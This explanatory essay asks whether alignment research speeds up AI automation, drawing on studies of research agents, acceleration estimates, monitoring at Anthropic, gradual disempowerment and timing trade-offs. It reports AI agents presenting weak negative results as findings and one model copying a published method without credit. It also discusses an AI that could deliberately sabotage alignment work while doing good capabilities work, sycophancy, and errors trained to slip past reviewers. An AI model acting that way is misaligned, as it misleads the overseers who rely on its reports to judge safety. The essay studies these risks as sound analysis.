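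Ability therefore looks like the tighter limit on inventing training methods. Results from two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, support this. Both had probably seen the human paper in training, so they didn't need to come up with the idea, but they still failed to match its results. Astra got closest, by partly copying the published method without acknowledging it.

### Two papers, both rejected

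Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found more evidence of poor judgment. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

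The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions similar to those the human researchers had taken. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as real findings. The reviewers scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

Dishonesty explains little of this failure. The agents had AI reviewers check their drafts over dozens of rounds. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that human reviewers later found. The agents added caveats and continued in the same direction. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of the model budget unspent. Agents that don't start again despite repeated rejections and enough budget to improve the paper lack something other than honesty or engineering skill. Kapoor and Narayanan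 (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, report that the research team disagreed on whether to call this a lack of creativity or an inability to let go of an early idea.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that they are known for doubting forecasts of explosive progress. Still, a second agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions. In November 2026, five models also fell short of the target on a set of 25 research tasks that required agents to design their own experiments and measures of success, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*.

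### Twice the pace, with people in charge

Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research substantially, despite these failures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work with internal data and about fifteen staff interviews. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

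The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

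Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outside readers can't check how METR reached its conclusion. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. IT Home's *Anthropic: Claude Already Leads 26% of Internal AI R&D Work* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology press, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records and messages, and Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task. A separate copy of Claude then rated the AI's role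 on Epoch AI's scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no people). "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely alone.

A model that rates how its own company uses it may have the same blind spots as the model being rated, and a count of tasks doesn't show which ones matter most. But the rise since February is too steep to dismiss easily, unless the rating standard became looser.

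Anthropic's staff also no longer check most individual actions. The agents made at least a billion decisions in August, and an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them. Other software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those reach a person. People in this loop mostly decide what to work on and whether a result is good enough to use.

### How much researchers have sped up

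The pace of progress may understate how much AI helps each researcher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats progress as the product of training compute and better methods. If better methods normally supply a share σ of the growth, doubling total growth without extra compute requires methods to improve

1 + 1/σ

times as fast. That is 3 times if σ is a half and 2.5 times if it is two thirds, which matches the range Cotra considers reasonable. She widens it to 2 to 3 for uncertainty. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers, and if the two matter equally, the work of researchers has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Each new idea is also harder to find than the last, so she settles on very roughly 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12.

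A tenfold speed-up leaves little room for slow human judgment. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of k, the whole job speeds up by

1/(1 − f + f/k).

However large k is, f must be at least 90% for the job to go ten times as fast. People at Anthropic still led about three quarters of the work in August, so a tenfold speed-up looks high. The estimate also depends on how much experiments matter. If researchers' work has a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a 2.5- to 3-fold improvement in methods requires a speed-up of only 3.7 to 4.8 times.

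These results are compatible with the rejected papers. METR's figures mostly cover tasks with clear answers. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although staff reported "signs of life". The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* similarly expected AI to take over engineering before it could generate ideas, and named reasoning, novelty and reliability as the difficulties.

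A good automatic check also makes an agent's honesty less important. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a program tests each algorithm the model proposes, so an exaggerated claim has no effect. Most published systems that try to do research autonomously are harder to verify. Of the 24 that Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined in *Autonomous Research Agents*, 83% came with code, but only 38% included the records needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% reported any check that a result was new.

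Better honesty and judgment would therefore speed up AI research least where it is already fastest. They would help more with choosing questions, interpreting results and abandoning bad ideas, which take up a growing share of researchers' time as AI speeds up their other work.

### Can anyone speed up only the useful skills?

Alignment research needs these skills too, and some safety researchers want to give AI more of them. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argue that AI must be broadly aligned, good at AI research and good at messy conceptual questions before people can hand alignment research over to it. They also think the handover would be safer with less capable models, which is a reason to develop the necessary skills early.

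In an online debate in 2026, a critic called making AI more reliable to help alignment research a bad bet. AI systems reason poorly about messy questions and do unreliable work when there is no clear answer to check against. The critic thinks these faults hold back both alignment research and AI research, so correcting them would speed up both. A technique developed for a narrow purpose may also spread to other uses. Telling a model to think step by step once looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers, but it helped lead to today's reasoning models.

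Speeding up capabilities and alignment research equally may leave safety worse off, because some safety work depends on calendar time. Giving researchers a better model won't make it much faster to pass a law, negotiate a pause or develop ways to verify how countries use their chips. Suppose AI will become dangerous in five years. If a fix speeds up capabilities by 10% and alignment research by 50%, the time left falls to about four and a half years, but researchers do as much alignment work as they would have done in 6.8 years at the old pace. If it speeds up both by 50%, they do the same amount of alignment work as before, and politicians have a third less time.

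A supporter of work on conceptual skills replied that the overlap is much smaller than this. Companies can already make models more inventive at mathematics and AI research by having them attempt a problem a vast number of times and rewarding the rare clever solution. In philosophy, nobody can reliably identify that solution, so the same method would often reward confusion. A company that wanted a more creative AI researcher would therefore have little reason to train it on philosophy. Similarly, the supporter argued, someone could make a model far better at discussing ethics in Ainu, a rare indigenous language of Japan, without making it much better at ethics in English.

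The same reply argued that companies already train general research skills so hard that outsiders could add little. An AI company uses its own research agents, so it notices false results, pays for the wasted experiments, and has reason to fix the faults itself. The reply expressed more concern about dangerous skills that companies aren't trying to improve, such as finding flaws in the controls on an AI system, because outsiders could make a larger difference there.

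*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an earlier forum post, challenges the assumption that somebody else would soon do the work anyway. Markets become efficient only when well-informed people work at it, and machine learning may still have gaps that nobody has noticed. The critic in the 2026 debate raised the same problem that came up over RLHF, which is that doing this work could speed up AI if companies have neglected it.

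That objection is strong for new general techniques and weaker for narrow data. Companies could neglect a collection of recorded discussions between philosophers because it does little for coding or AI research. A new way to train models on questions without clear answers would be useful almost everywhere, and a company could apply it to its research agents within weeks. The supporter largely agreed, and didn't think new general techniques were the most useful thing for safety researchers to work on. The critic wasn't certain that the approach does harm.

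Neither of them could settle how far the skills transfer. To test this, a researcher could train one copy of a model on conceptual problems and another on an equal amount of unrelated material, then give both the kind of open-ended research task that Kirgis and colleagues used. So far the evidence is mostly anecdotes about what has and hasn't generalised.

The critic also doubts that a lack of skill is the main obstacle in alignment research. Even an AI that does brilliant research is of limited use if people can't trust its conclusions about safety. Current models still flatter users and depart from the character their developers intended.

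### Convincing research that is wrong

AI could produce misleading alignment research without intending to. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute) argues that this could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system by accident. Much alignment research has no clear standard of success, and people make systematic errors in judging it. As a result, AI could make mistakes that nobody notices, or people could combine correct results into an overconfident safety assessment.

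Training can make such errors harder to find. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, of which reviewers can catch 80. Training on the reviewers' feedback removes 90% of those 80 and none of the other 20. The agent now makes 28 errors, so it looks far more reliable, but reviewers can catch only 8 of them. Their catch rate has dropped from 80% to 29%, which makes their work look less worthwhile under the review rule, although the 20 uncaught errors are as dangerous as before.

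AI's mistakes may also differ from the human ones that reviewers are used to, and its arguments may become too hard for people to follow. Copies of a model tend to share its errors. Suppose three studies support a claim that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong only 0.1% of the time. If there is a 5% chance that a shared blind spot makes all three wrong, they are all wrong about 5% of the time, even though each study is as reliable as before.

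Today's evidence doesn't test this worry well. The agents' papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had faults that their own AI reviewers could detect, and Owen and Bye found the lucky reruns by reading the records. More capable agents may make fewer obvious mistakes, leaving mainly subtle ones. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers have to train agents to do such hard-to-judge work reliably. The two main routes they see are helping people supervise work they can't easily judge and relying on good behaviour in checkable tasks to carry over to the rest. Either would probably also help a company automate the rest of its research.

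### An obstacle that both kinds of research share

If nobody can judge AI's research, work on capabilities should slow down too. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds some comfort in this. He expects companies to put a lot of effort into solving the problem because it limits so much valuable automation.

But he thinks the comfort is limited, because capabilities research is easier to judge. Much of it is what he calls "number-go-up" work, which is judged by whether a score improved. Some alignment research resembles ordinary science, with experiments and testable predictions, and people have a good record of evaluating that. The rest is conceptual, and people can evaluate it only by thinking about it, with much less success. A mistake about whether a powerful system is safe may also do far more harm than a mistake about whether a training method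 works. The two kinds of research differ even more if an AI is deliberately undermining the work, since it could do good work on capabilities and poor work on alignment.

Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental part of alignment research first. AI could run many experiments on how to supervise AI, how its behaviour generalises and how to detect deception, and people could use the results to decide when to trust it with conceptual work. The plan depends on the experiments happening early enough. If companies automate capabilities research long before the rest of science, much of the time for alignment research may have passed by the time better evaluation methods are available.

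Better judgment could help alignment research more than capabilities research, even if it speeds up both, because a smaller share of alignment work is easy to check. Suppose 80% of capabilities work is easy to check but only 40% of alignment work is, and AI does the checkable part ten times as fast. Capabilities research then runs at 3.6 times its old speed and alignment research at 1.6 times. Now suppose better judgment doubles the speed of the rest of the work in both fields. The speeds rise to 5.6 and 2.9 times the original, a gain of 56% for capabilities and 88% for alignment.

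If the time to dangerous AI shrinks in proportion, the five years in the earlier example become 3.2. Researchers complete 21% more alignment work, but there is 36% less time to pass laws and reach agreements. Capabilities also depend on computing power, so the actual loss of time would probably be smaller. The gain in alignment work would disappear if a little over a sixth of all the alignment work contained unnoticed errors.

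## Is faster automation a harm?

If alignment research brings automation forward by a year, people have a year less to prepare for it, but they also get its benefits a year sooner. The argument about alignment research assumes that sooner is worse on balance, which is probably false for some uses of AI.

### A year earlier on the road

Road crashes kill roughly 40,000 people a year in the US. Suppose driverless cars took over a tenth of American driving and cut deaths in that driving by 85%, the same reduction Waymo's cars achieved in serious-injury crashes. That would save 40,000 × 0.1 × 0.85, or 3,400 lives a year, though nobody has yet shown such a drop in deaths. At $10 million per death prevented, a year's delay would cost $34 billion.

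Suppose 300,000 drivers lost their jobs and each earned $20,000 less a year. Together they would lose $6 billion a year, much of which would go to passengers as lower fares or to the companies as profit. So the gains could easily exceed the losses, but the drivers would still have good reason to object, because nobody has to share the gains with them.

The case for speed is similar wherever AI makes fewer errors than the people it replaces, or where people would otherwise have no service. It is weaker where AI does the same work slightly more cheaply.

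### Time to adjust

People who lose their jobs to automation often earn less for a while, and many can't borrow enough to get through that period. Firms have no reason to consider this when they decide how fast to automate. In a model by Beraja and Zorzi, a government with no preference for redistribution would still slow automation considerably, which would raise welfare by 4%. Slowing automation would bring important gains even if the government also provided generous social insurance. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, likewise find that gradual change harms affected workers less, because they need time to move to other work.

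*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* concludes, more optimistically, that technological progress is always welcome, even if the government has few ways to tax and redistribute. It also finds a case for taxing robots. These results are compatible because a better machine can be beneficial even if firms install it too quickly.

Firms may also automate faster than is good for them. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each firm keeps the savings from replacing a worker but bears only part of the cost when that worker stops spending. Suppose replacing a worker saves a firm $20,000, and the lost spending reduces the combined profits of ten equal firms by $30,000. The firm that automates bears only $3,000 of that loss and gains $17,000 overall, while the ten firms together lose $10,000. This assumes that nothing replaces the lost spending. If owners spend their higher profits, or prices fall and customers buy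 more, the problem shrinks or disappears.

The harm that earlier automation does to workers depends on whether it is a one-off shift in dates or a lasting increase in pace. Suppose automation displaces 80,000 workers each year, and up to 100,000 displaced workers can find new jobs each year. The table shows how many are still waiting for a job.

| | After 1 year | After 4 years | After 10 years |
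|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything happens a year earlier | 60,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Automation is 50% faster from now on | 20,000 | 80,000 | 200,000 |

The one-off shift displaces two years' worth of workers in the first year, but the labour market catches up. With the lasting increase, the backlog keeps growing. An increase of up to 25% would create no backlog, so the harm depends on how close the labour market already is to its limit.

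An alignment method that firms would have found a year later anyway brings automation forward once. A method that also makes AI better at AI research could raise the pace of automation for much longer. But even steady progress can cause sudden losses. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models industries in which some firms use only people and others use only machines. In this model, small improvements in AI can drive all the firms that use only people out of business at once, when machine production becomes cheaper.

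### When institutions no longer need people

Workers have some influence because other people need their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose this influence even if each AI system did what its user asked. People steer governments and markets deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But these institutions also serve people because they can't function without human labour and thought. The paper suggests that this dependence may matter more than deliberate control, and is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

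A government needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, so it has reason to educate them and to keep at least some of them content. "Rentier states", which get much of their revenue from oil or similar sources, depend less on taxes and can more easily ignore their citizens. Other governments could end up in the same position if most of their revenue came from AI companies' profits. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police who will follow orders, but AI could replace many of them too.

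The people who carry out the work are part of this protection. Suppose a ministry wants to deny benefits unlawfully to thousands of people, and each person who knows about the plan has a 2% chance of leaking it. If 100 caseworkers know, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If AI agents do the work and only three officials know, the chance is 6%. A reliable agent that did what its user wanted would be a better tool for this than one that made frequent mistakes, unless its developer had trained it to refuse unlawful orders.

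Firms that insist on human oversight could lose business to firms that don't. As wages fell, people would have less power as customers. Kulveit and colleagues think people might still be richer than today but have less say over what the economy produces. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford necessities.

Efforts to fix one institution can weaken another. For example, if the government replaces lost wages with payments, people keep an income but come to rely on a government that no longer needs them.

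Keeping a person formally in charge may not be enough either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the teams that succeed are those where AI has distorted people's beliefs or values, important work could drift away from what people want even though a person still approves it.

### Who would lose power?

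*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay critical of the theory, accepts that wages could disappear but points out that someone would still own the companies. Suppose wages make up 60 of every 100 units of income and capital the other 40. If output triples and wages fall to zero, capital income rises from 40 to 300, and a 20% tax on it would replace all the lost wages. Governments could therefore easily use faster growth to pay for adjustment if they chose to.

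The essay says power is much more likely to become concentrated among owners, executives and officials than to be lost by everyone. It asks why the leaders of a few countries and companies would let themselves lose control if truthful AI advisers could warn them. It also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a good outcome because people are often selfish and incompetent, and that society can respond to a gradual problem as it develops.

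In the forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic likewise asked for a concrete story in which shareholders lose their purchasing power and politicians can't win votes by promising to feed people. One commenter doubted that good advice would be enough, because someone who would rather not question a cherished belief may get an AI that respects that wish, even if the belief leads to disaster. The experiments on sycophancy give this worry some support, since many people preferred an AI that agreed with them. *Also very rough response*, a reply to the critical essay, argues that the danger remains if "aligned" only means that AI does roughly what its developer wants and approves of.

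These objections are stronger against the claim that everyone loses power than against the claim that most people do. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* doesn't consider the problem an existential threat by itself, because humanity's potential would be "technically fulfilled" even if one billionaire took over and killed almost everyone else. But for nearly everyone alive, that outcome would be no better than extinction.

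In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also organise against threats they see coming, and he expects major social conflict before AI reaches its full abilities. This makes a gradual, unopposed loss of power less likely, though the conflict itself could be very damaging. But strikes work only while employers need the strikers, so resistance has to come before automation is complete, and faster automation leaves less time for it.

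### The nuclear comparison

The AI researcher Stephen Casper argues that technical alignment can't make AI safe without better institutions. He compares AI with nuclear technology, whose "alignment problem" he considers virtually solved, since power stations reliably produce energy and bombs destroy cities when their owners want them to. The world is still in danger of nuclear war because of the people and institutions that control the bombs. In his view, alignment is enough for safety only if the people in charge of AI are reliably responsible and interactions between many systems cause no disaster. Like Critch, he thinks progress in alignment can shorten timelines, and he adds that it can make deliberate misuse more harmful.

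A commenter who works on technical alignment replied that such work is still necessary, though not sufficient. The commenter argued that high-security laboratories were worth inventing even though some laboratories study dangerous viruses without adequate precautions, and that some people should develop the precautions while others try to get laboratories to use them.

Casper agreed that such precautions are good but objected to how much of the field's attention goes to alignment. He thought people were probably already good enough at it, which is hard to reconcile with the UK AI Security Institute's finding that models are becoming harder to monitor. The commenter expects future AI to be much harder to align than today's.

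Another commenter argued that aligned AI far more capable than people would help solve the institutional problems too. If so, institutions would have to cope for only a few difficult decades. They may still need most of that time to adapt. For example, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came into force in 1970, 25 years after the first atomic bombs.

### Learning from weak systems

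Releasing AI early can also help society prepare, because people can learn from its failures while it is still too weak to do great damage. Critch was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, since this helped the public understand AI's progress. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes a race but acknowledges the argument that slower AI development could slow alignment research, because that research needs capable systems to study.

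How much society can learn depends on the time between the arrival of weak and dangerous systems. Suppose a weak system will arrive in three years and a dangerous one in eight, which leaves five years to learn. Releasing only the weak system a year earlier leaves six. If both arrive a year earlier, there are still five. If all progress is 25% faster from now on, they arrive after 2.4 and 6.4 years, which leaves only four. Early release therefore helps most when it doesn't also speed up the next generation of AI. Society also has to notice the weak system's failures, which is harder when they are rare or when users enjoy them.

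The compute overhang argument, which Bostrom (2026) makes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is that chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause in AI development, so that progress would be explosive once the pause ended. If available computing power doubles every year, developers who stop for two years can use four times as much as soon as they resume, and society faces one large jump instead of two smaller ones. But chipmakers expand largely because AI companies buy their chips, so a pause would probably slow the growth in computing power too.

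A similar build-up can happen with deployment. If agents became much more capable but stayed too unreliable to act alone, a single fix could let firms drop review across many kinds of work at once. This is a reason to fix the faults early, while agents could take over less work.

Krueger, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, replies in *Sociotechnical AI safety* that removing people from decisions would cause a much larger jump than any unused hardware. Suppose an AI company runs an experiment in an hour and then discusses the result for two weeks. If it drops the discussion, each cycle takes one hour instead of 337. But if the experiment takes ten days, dropping the discussion makes the cycle only 2.4 times as fast. So the jump is largest where the machine's work is quick.

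Releasing AI early doesn't prevent this jump unless organisations also hand decisions over to it gradually, which competition may not allow. Krueger thinks people may have to forgo AI to a significant extent for a long time.

### How much risk is a year worth?

Bostrom makes the boldest case for speed. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could prevent most of them. He assumes people alive today have 40 years left on average, or 1,400 if medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability x, average life expectancy is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years as long as x is below 97%.

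This compares launching now with never launching. Waiting can be better than both if it makes the launch safer. If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of them die during each year of delay, so another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a safe launch by more than 2.5% in relative terms. Suppose the risk is 50% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of 10%. After nearly nine years the risk is down to 20%, and another year raises the chance of success only from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%, which no longer exceeds the share of people who die during that year.

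Old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch than young and comfortable people do. Bostrom advises developing the capability quickly and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment, when safety work may be most productive. His calculation counts only people alive today, and in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he said he wouldn't endorse that standpoint all things considered.

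If future generations count, whether faster automation is a harm depends on how humanity ends. Toby Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* compares bringing all progress forward once with speeding it up permanently. If something external, such as an asteroid, fixes the end date, bringing progress forward by a year replaces a year at today's level with an extra year at the final level. If a dangerous technology causes the end, the end may also come a year earlier, in which case humanity loses a year. The table assumes that a year is worth 1 today, 5 at the end and 3 on average over the next 1,000 years.

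| | End date stays the same | End date also comes sooner |
|---|---|---|
| All progress comes one year earlier | +4 | −1 |
| All progress is 1% faster permanently | +20 | −30 |

The importance of the permanent change grows with the length of humanity's future, while that of the one-off shift does not. Ord also notes that if somebody else would soon have found the same way to speed up progress, finding it first only brings progress forward once. Most individual alignment results are probably like this.

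The value of releasing a system earlier depends on how much harm its rare failures could do. Suppose a faulty update to driverless cars has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people. That adds one expected death a year, against 3,400 lives saved. An AI system with the same chance of killing all 8 billion people adds 800,000 expected deaths a year. Bostrom's reasoning would still favour using that system if it prevented most of the 62 million deaths that now happen each year, but the risk would be far too high if it only made office work cheaper.

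## Should alignment researchers change what they work on?

For a researcher who accepts that some alignment work speeds up automation, the choice of project depends on how much sooner the research produces each result, and on whether the benefit of having that result a month sooner outweighs the harm of deployment coming a month sooner.

### A rule for comparing projects

Let m be the number of months by which a project brings a result forward, b the safety benefit of having that result for a month, and c the cost of deploying AI a month earlier. The project is worth

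m(b − c).

The table compares two hypothetical projects, with amounts in millions of dollars. The first makes an invoicing agent more accurate, using a method that AI companies would find two months later. The second detects hidden misbehaviour, using a method that nobody else would develop for two years.

| | Error fix | Detection method |
|---|---|---|
| Months brought forward, m | 2 | 24 |
| Monthly safety benefit, b | 10 | 3 |
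| Monthly cost of earlier deployment, c | 4 | 1 |
| Value, m(b − c) | 12 | 48 |

The detection method is worth four times as much as the error fix, although it does less good each month. The error fix is worth more if companies would need more than eight months to find it, or if someone else would develop the detection method within six months. It is also worth more if the detection method has less than a one-in-four chance of working, or if the method's monthly cost c is above $2.5 million. If c is above $3 million, the detection method does net harm, and being two years ahead of everyone else increases that harm.

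Whether a project is good or bad therefore depends on b and c, while m determines how good or bad it is.

The rule assumes that getting a result sooner brings deployment forward by the same amount of time. If the invoicing agent also needs a permit that will take a year, the error fix doesn't bring deployment forward, and the fix's value rises from $12 million to $20 million. The rule also treats the change as a one-off shift in dates, so it understates the harm from a method that permanently speeds up AI research.

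### How small are the side effects?

Some researchers would carry on as before because they think their effect on AI progress is tiny. Christiano put the effect of his own work on RLHF at a few days. The forum post *I Would Have Solved Alignment* calls nearly all forms of individual withdrawal "highly counterproductive". Alignment researchers in one survey generally disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might advance capabilities, though about two thirds seemed to support slowing or pausing AI.

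This view is plausible for a typical project because total investment in AI is so large. Suppose a $1 million alignment project helps capabilities as much as $10 million of ordinary AI spending would. Habryka's lowest estimate of AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion, so the project adds the equivalent of 0.005%. If investment grows by 50% a year, even a lasting increase of that size puts investment only about an hour ahead of where it would otherwise be.

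But a few projects may have most of the effect on timelines. A commenter on *I Would Have Solved Alignment* argued that some work shortens timelines massively for very little safety benefit, and that researchers won't recognise such work if they decide in advance not to think about whether it shortens timelines.

The essay *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* objects that small advances compound, so a slight gain now could bring dangerous AI much closer. A commenter replied that researchers need only estimate how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same advance. The commenter is right if the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached. If capabilities double every year, the field needs 26 days to improve by 5%, so a sudden 5% gain brings every later milestone forward by 26 days. That head start stays at 26 days even as the gap in capabilities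 grows, unless the advance also attracts new investment, as ChatGPT did.

The essay's other objection is harder to answer. If every alignment researcher excuses a small acceleration because others would cause it anyway, the accelerations add up. If ten alignment teams could each find the same method, one month apart, the first team brings it forward by only a month. But if none of the ten worked on it, companies might need another year to find it. When other alignment researchers are likely to reason the same way, m should be an estimate of how long companies would take to find the method by themselves.

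### The comparison with clean energy

AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, welcomes the commercial value of that research. It compares alignment with solar power, which cost $100 per watt in the 1970s and now costs less than $0.30. Many buyers choose solar power because it is cheap, whatever they think about the climate. AE Studio hopes companies will choose aligned AI in the same way, and lists ten recent papers in which methods often presented as safety measures also improved performance.

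Solar power reduces pollution mainly by replacing coal and gas. Reliable AI similarly replaces unreliable AI, but companies also use it for work that people used to do or check. The comparison with solar power leaves out this second effect, which is the one that worries critics. The comparison does support public funding for methods that aren't profitable yet, since solar power needed decades of research and subsidies before it could compete.

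Companies also spend more on the kinds of safety that have commercial value. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of making its language model safer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Outside researchers can probably make the most difference on these harms, particularly if the remedy has to be built into the underlying language model.

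A method can also be cheap enough for companies to adopt but not profitable enough for them to invent. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) may describe an example. Its method adds artificial text to the data a model first learns from. This needs no new algorithm and seems to have only a marginal effect on general capabilities. A company loses little by using such a method, but it has little reason to develop one, and using one gives it little reason to deploy its model sooner.

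AE Studio wants governments to fund more unorthodox alignment research. One reader worried that AI companies would collect the subsidies for ordinary capabilities work by calling it safety research, and doubted that officials could tell the difference.

### Measuring both effects

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) ask researchers to measure how much a method advances its safety goal, and to use standard tests, such as image recognition accuracy, to measure how much it improves general capabilities. A method that improves both has what they call "capabilities externalities". They want safety research to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, and they advise more cautious researchers to leave general capabilities almost unchanged.

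For example, a model can become more truthful by knowing more facts, by judging its own uncertainty better or by being more honest about what it believes. Knowing more facts plainly makes it more capable, so Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend working on the other two. They are wary of training on users' preferences, because users prefer smarter models.

Researchers have to run the measurements because plausible guesses are often wrong. In Ren and colleagues' data, two halves of the same test of social bias gave opposite results. When the passage didn't contain enough information to answer the question, more capable models tended to do worse (a correlation of −37%). When the passage gave the answer, they tended to do better (77%), yet AI companies have reported scores on that half as evidence of safety. Scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions used in research on supervising advanced AI,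 had a 78% correlation with general capability. These correlations compare different models, so finding out what a particular method does to one model requires the before-and-after measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend.

A project with a lower ratio of safety to capability can still be the better one. Suppose one project adds 10 points of safety and 1 of capability, while another adds 40 and 8. The first has twice the ratio, but if each point of capability offsets 2 points of safety, the first has a net benefit of 8 points and the second 24. The first is better only if each point of capability offsets more than about 4.3 points of safety.

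The balance test also misses much of the effect on jobs, because a method can let a company drop review without making the system more capable. Suppose an agent makes 30 errors in 1,000 invoices, and researchers make its stated confidence more informative, so that the 200 invoices with the lowest confidence contain 27 of the errors. The agent still makes 30 errors, so an accuracy test shows no change. But if the company checks only those 200 invoices instead of all 1,000, at $4 each, it saves $3,200 on review. With a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, 2.4 more errors get through, which cost $1,200 at $500 each. The company saves $2,000 overall and needs a fifth of the reviewing hours. To detect this, researchers would have to measure a third quantity, the amount of review a typical customer could drop.

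Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the worry that safety work would create false confidence and lead companies to deploy models earlier. They replied that many companies at the time had no credible safety efforts, but that researchers should watch for the problem in future. That reply is now dated, since several leading developers have safety teams and advertise their work.

Separating safety from capability also matters when a laboratory decides how to use its computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Moving chips from customers to safety research does not change when new capabilities arrive. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, doing this early lowers the chance to 51%, while customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they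 would have received during the transition. The best rule Gan tested that also slows capabilities research improves on this by less than one percentage point. Committing to a fixed division in advance loses little unless the safety work also advances capabilities. In that case, learning the size of this side effect changes which divisions a regulator can accept.

### Research that nobody can hurry

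Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, rejects the argument that research is good as long as it advances alignment more than capabilities. He thinks the argument leaves out how much alignment research has to happen in sequence.

In his example, aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) takes 1,000 person-years. Many people can work on 900 of them at the same time, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer makes success impossible, even if it completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work.

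In this example, the two lost years matter only if AGI would have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. If AGI is 20 years away, there isn't enough time for the 25-year pieces with or without the project, and if it is 35 years away, there is enough time either way.

Now suppose that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 40 years from now. The 25-year pieces then have a 50% chance of being ready in time (15 of the 30 possible years), and the project lowers this to 43% (13 of 30). If the rest of the work has an independent chance of being ready, the project is worthwhile when it raises that chance by a factor of more than 15/13, for example from 60% to 70%. A project that delays the 25-year pieces by a week needs to raise it by a factor of 1.0013, from 60% to slightly under 60.1%. Soares shows that a good ratio isn't sufficient, but most projects cause far less than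 two years of delay, and a modest benefit can justify them.

If dangerous AI is five years away and alignment work takes 25, avoiding a few weeks of acceleration won't help. Humanity would need a long pause, or AI that can do the slow conceptual work much faster. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that time would still matter if AI did most of the alignment research. Suppose AI could finish the remaining work in two years. Losing six months would then be disastrous if dangerous AI was 28 months away, but harmless if it was four years away.

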